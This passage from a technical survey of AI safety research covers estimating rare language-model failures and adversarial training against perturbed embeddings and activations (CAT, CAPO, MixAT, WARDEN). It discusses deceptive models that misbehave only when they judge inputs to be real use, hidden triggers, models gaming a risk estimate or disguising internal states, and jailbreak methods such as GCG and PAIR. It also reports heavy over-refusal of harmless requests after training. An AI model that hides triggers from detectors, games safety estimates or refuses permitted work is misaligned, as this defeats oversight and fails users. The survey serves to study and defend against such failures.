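Both importance sampling estimators, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, adds that ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. The results also varied a fair amount between input distributions.

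This disappointed ARC, which was more interested in activation extrapolation. In the online exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher who had worked on ARC's agenda called the paper a negative, though not conclusive, result for that agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

The ranking depends on how the scoring treats errors, though. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark and found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The original scoring used the Itakura–Saito loss, which in Parulekar and Liu's form is

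$$r-\ln r-1,\qquad r=\frac{\text{true probability}}{\text{estimate}}$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by passing every estimate through a fitted curve, which turns a zero into a small positive number. But fitting the curve requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer wouldn't have. Estimators that often return zero may therefore be too high in the published ranking.

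Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also built an estimator, GA-AMLS, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones.

1. Start with a population of activation vectors drawn from a fitted distribution.
2. Measure how close each vector comes to making the target win.
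3. Discard the vectors below a threshold and replace them with copies of the rest.
4. Move the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target wins, then multiply together the shares that survived each time.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of eight thresholds, the estimate is 1 in 100 million. When the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer an estimator with this bias. GA-AMLS sometimes gave estimates far below the true probability, which Parulekar and Liu attributed to a poor fit between its assumed distribution and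 the real activations.

### Triggers nobody can construct

Importance sampling returns zero unless it draws at least one failing input, so it is useful when failures are rare but a search can find them. It can't help with the RSA-2048 model, because no known method of choosing inputs would produce the factors in a reasonable time.

An estimator that works from the model's internal structure doesn't have this limit. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. It isn't feasible to find an input with a particular hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. In another of ARC's examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only if an output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a different feature of the model causes each extreme, and each feature is active 1% of the time,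 then assuming the features are independent gives a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

Such an estimate might also expose a deceptive model. ARC argues that a model which misbehaves only on inputs it classifies as real use will occasionally misclassify a test input. Its failure probability on test inputs might be tiny but still much higher than an honest model's, because a complex harmful action is very unlikely to happen by accident. The estimate then only has to be accurate enough to distinguish these two probabilities. This works only if the detector recognises at least some of the model's harmful actions. If the model can identify a harmful action that the detector never recognises, it can misbehave in that way without raising the estimate.

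The independence assumption is also least reliable when a network has been built or trained to violate it. ARC describes a two-layer network in which the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but an estimator that models one layer at a time may discard the information about how the first answer was computed. It would then treat the two answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

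No efficient method can be accurate for every network, unless some famously hard problems turn out to be easy. For example, a model might fail when its input satisfies a logical formula made of 100 clauses, each of which holds for seven-eighths of random inputs. Treating the clauses as independent gives a failure probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a reasonable guess for a randomly chosen formula, but it could be far too low if training selected the formula to be easy to satisfy. ARC hopes to update the estimate as training changes the model, so that the estimator uses the same information that shaped the model. It hasn't shown that this is possible for a trained language model.

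### Using the estimate as a training penalty

If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, a developer can add it to the training loss and use gradient descent to lower it. This calculation would replace the overseer's judgement in Hubinger's penalty. With importance sampling, the penalty comes from failing inputs that the estimator has found, so ARC considers this essentially the same as adversarial training. Activation extrapolation differs from adversarial training because it can produce a penalty when nobody has found a failing input.

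ARC sketches a version that resembles the min-max objective. The adversary chooses the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over inputs to maximize the estimated failure probability. The estimator approximates the activations at each layer by another normal distribution, until it reaches the output. Training then changes the model to lower the estimate. The adversary therefore only has to find a region that might contain a failure, not the failure itself.

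Training could also lower the estimate without making the model safer. In the GLD example, reducing the standard deviation of the gap from 2 to 1.5 would cut the estimate from about 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 76 billion. A model could do this by behaving more uniformly on ordinary inputs while still failing on a rare trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. It therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained to lower its estimates.

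ARC has since turned to simpler networks to develop such an estimator. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's narrower goal for 2025, which was to learn more about a network's outputs than random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. The method passes summary statistics such as means and variances through the layers without running the network on any inputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can also beat sampling on rare events.

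These networks haven't been trained, so they contain no learned triggers. The result is evidence that calculation can beat sampling when the weights are random, which is when assuming independence is most reasonable. In a 2025 talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton still favoured methods that examine a model's internals.

### Estimating the risk of a whole response

A harmful answer usually takes many tokens, and a developer could block a single bad token. Several groups have therefore estimated the probability of whole harmful responses, mostly using methods that improve on random sampling.

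Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the query fixed and estimate how often repeated sampling would produce a harmful answer. They use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model. Adding a vector to the copy's hidden activations makes harmful answers more common, and the importance weights correct for this. In one variant, the altered copy writes the first part of an answer and the original model finishes it, which keeps the distribution of sampled answers closer to the original model's. A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, reports that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and that the post's own technique needs about 30 times fewer.

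*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* does not change the model, but shifts sampling effort towards promising responses while the model is still writing them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which needs no access to the model's internals. Like GA-AMLS, it works through events of increasing severity, but it searches over prompts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also combines methods for generating rare responses with estimates of their probability and of the error. All of these methods need to reach the rare behaviour, so they can't detect a trigger they can't produce.

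### Forecasting from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how bad the worst query will be when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small, nonzero elicitation probability, so a test with no failures is still informative.

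Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

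The main experiments used generated queries asking for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must often have been much further off.

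Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used the method to predict whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. These predictions were correct in 75% of cases. The method also usefully forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what a model does in practice.

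Small risks add up over many queries, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of them produces a harmful response. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half the error of the simpler method.

The forecasts rely on risk growing steadily from the tested queries to the untested ones. A trojan breaks this pattern because a model's behaviour on queries without the trigger may not indicate what happens when the trigger appears. The method is therefore best suited to behaviour that a model already shows weakly on many queries, such as complying with a jailbreak.

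### What the estimates assume about deployment

Every estimate refers to some distribution of inputs, and it can be correct for that distribution but badly wrong about actual use.

| Method | What is random | What it assumes about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | The input | Inputs follow a distribution that assigns each a known probability, with independent tokens in the tests |
| GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS | The input | The sampled inputs resemble those in use, and rare activations follow the fitted distribution |
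| Calculation for random MLPs | The input | Inputs are normally distributed |
| Sampling from an altered model | The response to a given query | Developers know which queries will arrive and how often |
| RARETRAP | The prompt | Prompts in use resemble a fixed reference distribution |
| Extreme-value forecast | The query and the response | Queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the risk keeps growing at the same rate |

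The estimate is still useful if the inputs in use differ modestly from the test distribution. If the estimate is right and no input is more than K times as likely in use as in the test distribution, the failure probability in use is at most K times the estimate. With a K of 1,000 and an estimate of 1 in a trillion, it is at most 1 in a billion. But an attacker who knows a failing input can send it on purpose, and K may then be so large that the bound is useless. For example, if a model failed only when given a factor of RSA-2048, random digits would trigger the failure with a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸, but someone who had the factors could type one in.

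ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or using the attackers' search process as the distribution, so that realistic failures get some probability. It acknowledges that neither would catch a deceptive model that waits for something the developers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. ARC hopes to understand the inputs a model will meet as well as the model does, and to include that knowledge in the estimate. *ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 critique, lists handling the real input distribution as a separate part of the programme from building the estimators.

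## Training language models against perturbed embeddings

Training a language model to lower its estimated failure probability is still mostly a proposal. Researchers already use a simpler relaxation, in which the adversary keeps the prompt but slightly perturbs the embeddings of its tokens. PGD can then attack a language model much as it attacks an image classifier, with far less computation than a search over text. But users can enter only text, so the method is useful only if a model that learns to resist perturbed embeddings also resists attacks made of real text.

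### Why embeddings are easier to attack than text

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token strings. Text can't change in small steps, so an attack such as GCG has to test many of these strings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of runs of the model.

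An adversary that changes embeddings directly can move them by small amounts. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the prompt is the first token. The adversary may move its embedding by up to 0.3, and the log-probability of a harmful answer rises by 2 for every unit moved along either axis. The gradient points diagonally, so the adversary does best by moving the embedding to about (0.21, 0.21), which raises the log-probability by about 0.85.

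No token has that embedding, so no text could produce this attack. The other two tokens are a distance of 1 away, outside the ball of radius 0.3. Replacing the first token with either of them would raise the log-probability by 2, more than any point in the ball does. Resisting every attack in the ball therefore guarantees nothing about how the model handles changes to the text.

A radius of 1 would include all three tokens, but it would also let the adversary turn the prompt into any other prompt of the same length. Training would still treat the result as a harmful request, even if the new embeddings matched a harmless one, so the model would learn to refuse harmless requests too. No radius covers attacks that add text, because the adversary changes only the embeddings already in the prompt.

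### Earlier uses in smaller models

Virtual adversarial training, an early method, looks for the small perturbation that most changes a model's own prediction, then trains the model to change its prediction less. SMART and FreeLB (both 2020) applied related ideas to the embeddings of models such as BERT, which analyse text but don't write it. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, SMART used attacks to make a model respond more smoothly to changes in its embeddings, while FreeLB used them to keep its output the same. This early work was mostly meant to improve performance on new examples of ordinary tasks and focused less on deliberate attacks.

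The benefit to ordinary performance still appears in some models that score text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained search models and reward models (which score a language model's answers) against one-step embedding attacks. Average performance rose from 57.0 to 58.1 for models that retrieve passages and from 61.5 to 62.2 for models that rerank them, but stayed at 63.3 for reward models.

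The training also made word swaps somewhat less effective, although real swaps lie outside the ball. An attacker using gradients to choose the swaps needed an average of 123 edits to fool the reward model, up from 94. The training barely helped against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the reranker's score in 20.1% of cases, down from 21.1%. Training directly on inserted text reduced the rate to 0.2%.

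### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues adapted embedding attacks to models that write text. Their first method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), follows R2D2 but searches over embeddings instead of text. Each harmful request x comes with a harmful target t, and the refusal r is always "Sorry, I can't do that." A round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch with about seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.
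2. Look up the embeddings E(x) of each harmful request.
3. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful target more probable, keeping each token's embedding within ε of its original position.
4. Update the model so that, given the perturbed embeddings, the target becomes less probable and the refusal more probable.
5. In the same update, train on the ordinary conversations without perturbing them.

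Steps 4 and 5 minimise the loss

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=\tfrac12\bigl[\log p_\theta(t\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta)\bigr]-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here δ is the perturbation from step 3, x_u is an ordinary request, and y_u is its answer. Without the last term, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

The first term is log p, where p is the probability of the target, whereas R2D2 uses −log(1 − p). If p falls from 0.01 to 0.005, R2D2's loss drops by only 0.005, while log p drops by 0.69. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version and couldn't find settings that left a model both robust and useful. But log p has no lower limit, so it can dominate training and make the model refuse ordinary requests. To prevent this, Xhonneux and colleagues set a cutoff, usually at −5, below which making the target less likely hardly lowers the loss.

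The radius ε was small, at 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length for the models with 7 billion parameters. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a ball of this radius around one extends only about a twentieth of the way to the other.

The second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the attacked model with the original model p₀, which sees the unperturbed request:

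$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(t\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Bigl(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful text towards the refusal. With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when h equals 2, where the odds of refusing have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Shifting the model further raises the loss, which keeps the model close to the original. Because h measures only the change from the original, a model that was ten times as likely to produce the harmful text as the refusal is still 1.35 times as likely to produce it under attack when the loss reaches zero.

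### How well the training carried over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They attacked them with GCG and two methods that produce more natural text: AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the prompt. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, the test of conversation that Mazeika and colleagues used.

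| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 |
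| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

The paper's text calls the Zephyr model CAT, but its results table labels it CAPO. In these tests, GCG and AutoDAN also had a 0% success rate against the R2D2 model, but PAIR succeeded in 60% of attempts according to the table and 40% according to the text.

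Training on embeddings clearly helped against GCG. The results against PAIR were much less consistent, with no improvement for Phi-3-Mini under CAT and little for Mistral. One possible reason is that GCG adds to the original request, while PAIR rewrites all of it and so moves much further from the embeddings used in training.

Each rate comes from only 40 harmful requests, so one request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Even zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. An attack that puts examples of compliance in the prompt still succeeded 17.5% of the time against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, down from 85%.

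Most of the gain comes from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma on the CAPO loss without an attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. With an attack, it fell by 52.5 points. A single attack step worked about as well as ten. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. Given the reported p-value of 0.0075, they probably computed this correlation from only four models.

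Robustness to the embedding attacks was limited to the ball. Without a limit on ε, the embedding attack broke every model they tested.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller gain for Llama 2 in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. GCG succeeded in 30% of attempts on a published CAT version of the model, compared with 32.5% on the original. Different attack settings and test requests may explain some of the gap between this result and the earlier fall from 42.5% to 5%, but the earlier figures aren't a stable estimate of CAT's effect.

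### How much computation it saves

One R2D2 attack on a prompt takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, while an embedding attack takes 20. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues counted 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2 therefore uses about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. However, their count assumes that R2D2 attacks 32 prompts in each round, while Mazeika and colleagues describe attacking eight.

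The reduction in measured running time is smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports about 13 processor-hours for CAT on Zephyr, compared with the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2 on the same kind of processor. A tenfold reduction still matters because it lets the adversary attack the current model in every round instead of reusing old attacks.

### The cost to ordinary requests

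MMLU scores fell by less than four points in every case, but a model can do well on MMLU and still refuse far too much in conversation. This is because developers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that identify text as part of a conversation, and run safety tests with it. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated MMLU's 5,700 questions with the template, the original Zephyr refused none, the version trained on embeddings refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308.

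Most of the training requests are also blunt commands, so a model can learn to refuse that style instead of harmful content. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when commanded to, but agreed when asked politely. It responded the same way to requests for bomb-building instructions. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% before this training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO, while the other models trained against perturbed embeddings answered at least 95%.

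Tests of open-ended answers show larger losses. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) retrained six models with CAT and had another language model compare their answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral 7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%. The losses varied greatly between models even though Fu and Wang had loosened the cutoffs to preserve usefulness.

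### MixAT moves the ball to a real attack

Jailbreaks that reword a request land far outside the small ball around it. Dékány and colleagues therefore had the adversary reword the request first and then perturb the embeddings of the new wording. In the example with three tokens, this means moving to (1,0) or (0,1) and drawing the ball of radius 0.3 there. The adversary's set becomes

$$\{\,E(x')+\delta\ :\ x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

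where R(x) contains rewordings of the request x. MixAT draws these from a collection of 40 persuasion strategies, known as PAP, because they are cheap to generate and varied. For each batch, it starts the embedding attack from a reworded request with probability 0.5 and otherwise from the plain one. The losses are the same kind as in CAT, including the one on ordinary conversations.

Dékány and colleagues also changed their measure of success to ALO-ASR (at-least-one attack success rate), which counts a request as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. Different attacks often succeed on different requests, so the combined rate can be high even when the rate for each attack is low. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30%. The table shows some of the results for Zephyr 7B, again on 40 requests. DualAT is a variant that trains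 on reworded requests and on perturbed plain requests, but never perturbs the reworded ones.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings only (CAT) | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
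| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Rewording and perturbation protect against different attacks, so combining them works much better than using either alone. The seven tests include plain harmful requests with no attack. The paper lists MixAT's combined rate as 12.5% in the text and 15% in the table, a difference of one request.

Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training mix nearly closed the remaining gap, but raised training time on one processor from about 2 hours to 16. MixAT itself cost an estimated $11 on Zephyr, compared with $20 for CAT, because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer.

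The advantage held for three other models. The table compares them on the combined attack rate, MMLU and XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that a model may mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Combined rate, original | Combined rate, CAT | Combined rate, MixAT | MMLU, original → MixAT | XSTest requests answered, original → MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 56.2 → 55.8 | 98.8% → 74.0% |
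| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 60.8 → 59.1 | 98.0% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 77.7 → 75.6 | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 81.1 → 80.7 | 98.8% → 47.2% |

MixAT's gains therefore come with serious drawbacks. Three of the four models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. CAT caused about as many refusals on those three models but protected them much less well, so MixAT offers a better trade-off. MT-Bench scores also fell, from 8.5 to 6.2 for Qwen2.5 14B.

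A developer can adjust this trade-off after training. MixAT keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Multiplying the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the fully trained one. On Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues found that values from 0.5 to 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability.

Training also works better when the adversary attacks the model as it changes. When Dékány and colleagues built all the attacks on the original model before training began, the combined rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. The MixAT version of Llama 3 was also vulnerable to repeated attempts. When they sampled ten answers to each request, more random sampling hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers but raised the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful.

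### A theory of why embedding attacks help

Fu and Wang tried to explain why training against perturbed embeddings should help against adversarial text. They studied a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention, on in-context linear regression. In this task, the prompt contains N examples, each a list of numbers x with an answer y = w·x, followed by a new x without its answer. The weights w are different in every prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

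The model first multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W. In training, the adversary may move each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, it instead changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, which represents adding a harmful suffix to a prompt. Fu and Wang couldn't solve the training problem directly, so they replaced its loss with an upper bound and solved that. For the resulting model, they proved that the worst-case error satisfies

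$$\text{error}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how much W stretches its input in different directions. The O(·) notation leaves out constant factors. If the singular values stay the same, a larger ε makes the first term smaller, so training against larger perturbations of the embeddings tightens the guarantee about the inputs.

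The solution also shows that the model becomes robust by relying less on the examples. In the one-dimensional case with many examples, inputs of variance 1 and W fixed at 1, its prediction is about w·x/(1 + ε²). It predicts half the right answer when ε is 1 and a tenth when ε is 3. This reduces the effect of an attack on the examples, but it also makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking. The bound allows this loss of accuracy because its last term doesn't shrink to zero.

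The theory doesn't deal with the main difficulty, which is that text is discrete. Fu and Wang point out that a language model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1. Swapping one token for another then moves the input a distance of 1.41. But the theorem assumes normally distributed inputs that the attacker can change by any small amount. It therefore explains how robustness passes through a matrix, but not how robustness to small changes would extend to token swaps.

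The bound does suggest a way to improve training, since it favours singular values that are neither very large nor very small. With ε at 1, singular values of 3 and 1 make the fraction (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41, leaving aside the factor for the test attack. Two singular values of 2 make it 32/17, or about 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to the CAT loss:

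$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

The table compares this method, ER-CAT, with ordinary CAT. Each GCG rate is an average over five attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, and the win rate is the measure of open-ended answers described above.

| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
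| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT gives a better trade-off on some models, but on Llama 3.1 it lowers the win rate by a further 16 points for a very small gain against GCG. The improvements are also hard to attribute to the penalty. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself preserve more of Vicuna's usefulness. Raising β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on robustness or win rate. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser hides the effect of β by rescaling the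 gradients.

### WARDEN gives hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all minimise an average over the training attacks, so a few attacks that still work can have little influence. Zhang and colleagues' WARDEN leaves the attacks as they are but gives more weight to those with a high loss. Like the approach of Sinha and colleagues, it trains against the worst distribution near the training data, but WARDEN's adversary can only change how much each example counts, while theirs can alter the examples.

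WARDEN limits the change in the weights by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weighting, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the limit is η and the losses in a batch are L₁ to Lₙ, duality turns the adversary's problem into a search for a single number λ:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\eta+\tau\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Bigr),\qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa$$

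Here κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). Suppose three attacks in a batch have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 4. With τ at 10, the fourth gets 31% of the weight, little more than the 25% it would get in an unweighted average. With τ at 1, it gets 87%.

Zhang and colleagues either learned λ along with the model or solved for the best value at every step. The table shows whichever version had the lower average attack success rate across plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last column gives the share of the 40 harmless commands that the model answered.

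| Model and base method | Average attack success, base → WARDEN | Harmless commands answered, base → WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5% → 3.9% | 90% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1.3% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10% → 5.6% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
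| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% → 0.1% | 85% → 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

Reweighting helped most where many attacks still worked against the base method, as with CAPO on Mistral. MMLU scores stayed within two points of the base method's in every row. Some of the other gains came with far more refusals. For example, Zephyr with CAPO and WARDEN refused more than half of the harmless commands. On Llama 3, solving for λ at each step kept the share of harmless commands answered at 100%, but attack success fell only to 4.5%.

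Reweighting can make the model less robust if its strength is poorly chosen. In a separate test on Mistral with CAPO, a fixed λ of 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. Learning λ, starting from 5, gave 36.9%. Setting the limit η too high also made the model less robust, probably because a few hard examples then dominated training.

WARDEN only reweights the attacks already in the training data, so it can't make up for missing ones. The tests also leave out PAIR and all other attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, although PAIR was the attack that CAT handled worst on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral.

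## Training against perturbed hidden activations

An embedding attack changes only a language model's first vectors, but the same kind of search can run at any later layer. Deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may require only a small change to the hidden activations. For example, the RSA-2048 model must compute somewhere whether its input contains the factors, and an adversary who can't supply the factors might still be able to change the result of that check.

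### From a proposal to experiments

Christiano had suggested letting a relaxed adversary control part of the model's computation. Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed training against such an adversary, which readers of the post call "the Surgeon". One reader welcomed the idea because the lack of a practical method had seemed a major obstacle to relaxed adversarial training.

As with Hubinger's proposal, readers discussed whether a model could learn to disguise its internal states instead of behaving better. The proposal to perturb activations seems to assume that deception develops gradually, so that small changes expose a slightly deceptive model before it can hide. A respondent agreed that this was an assumption. One reader suggested training the adversary alongside the model so that the adversary wouldn't fall behind.

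In 2018, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers while training them on the large ImageNet collection. According to Casper and colleagues, this and several smaller studies found that latent adversarial training (LAT) could improve both accuracy on clean images and robustness to small pixel changes. Casper and colleagues later used LAT for a different purpose, to protect against failures that developers hadn't foreseen, and they credit Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for earlier writing on the idea.

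### The objective and a training step

As before, f turns the input into hidden activations and g turns those into the output. The objectives for input-space adversarial training and LAT differ only in where the adversary adds its perturbation δ:

$$\text{Input space:}\quad \min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\bigr)$$

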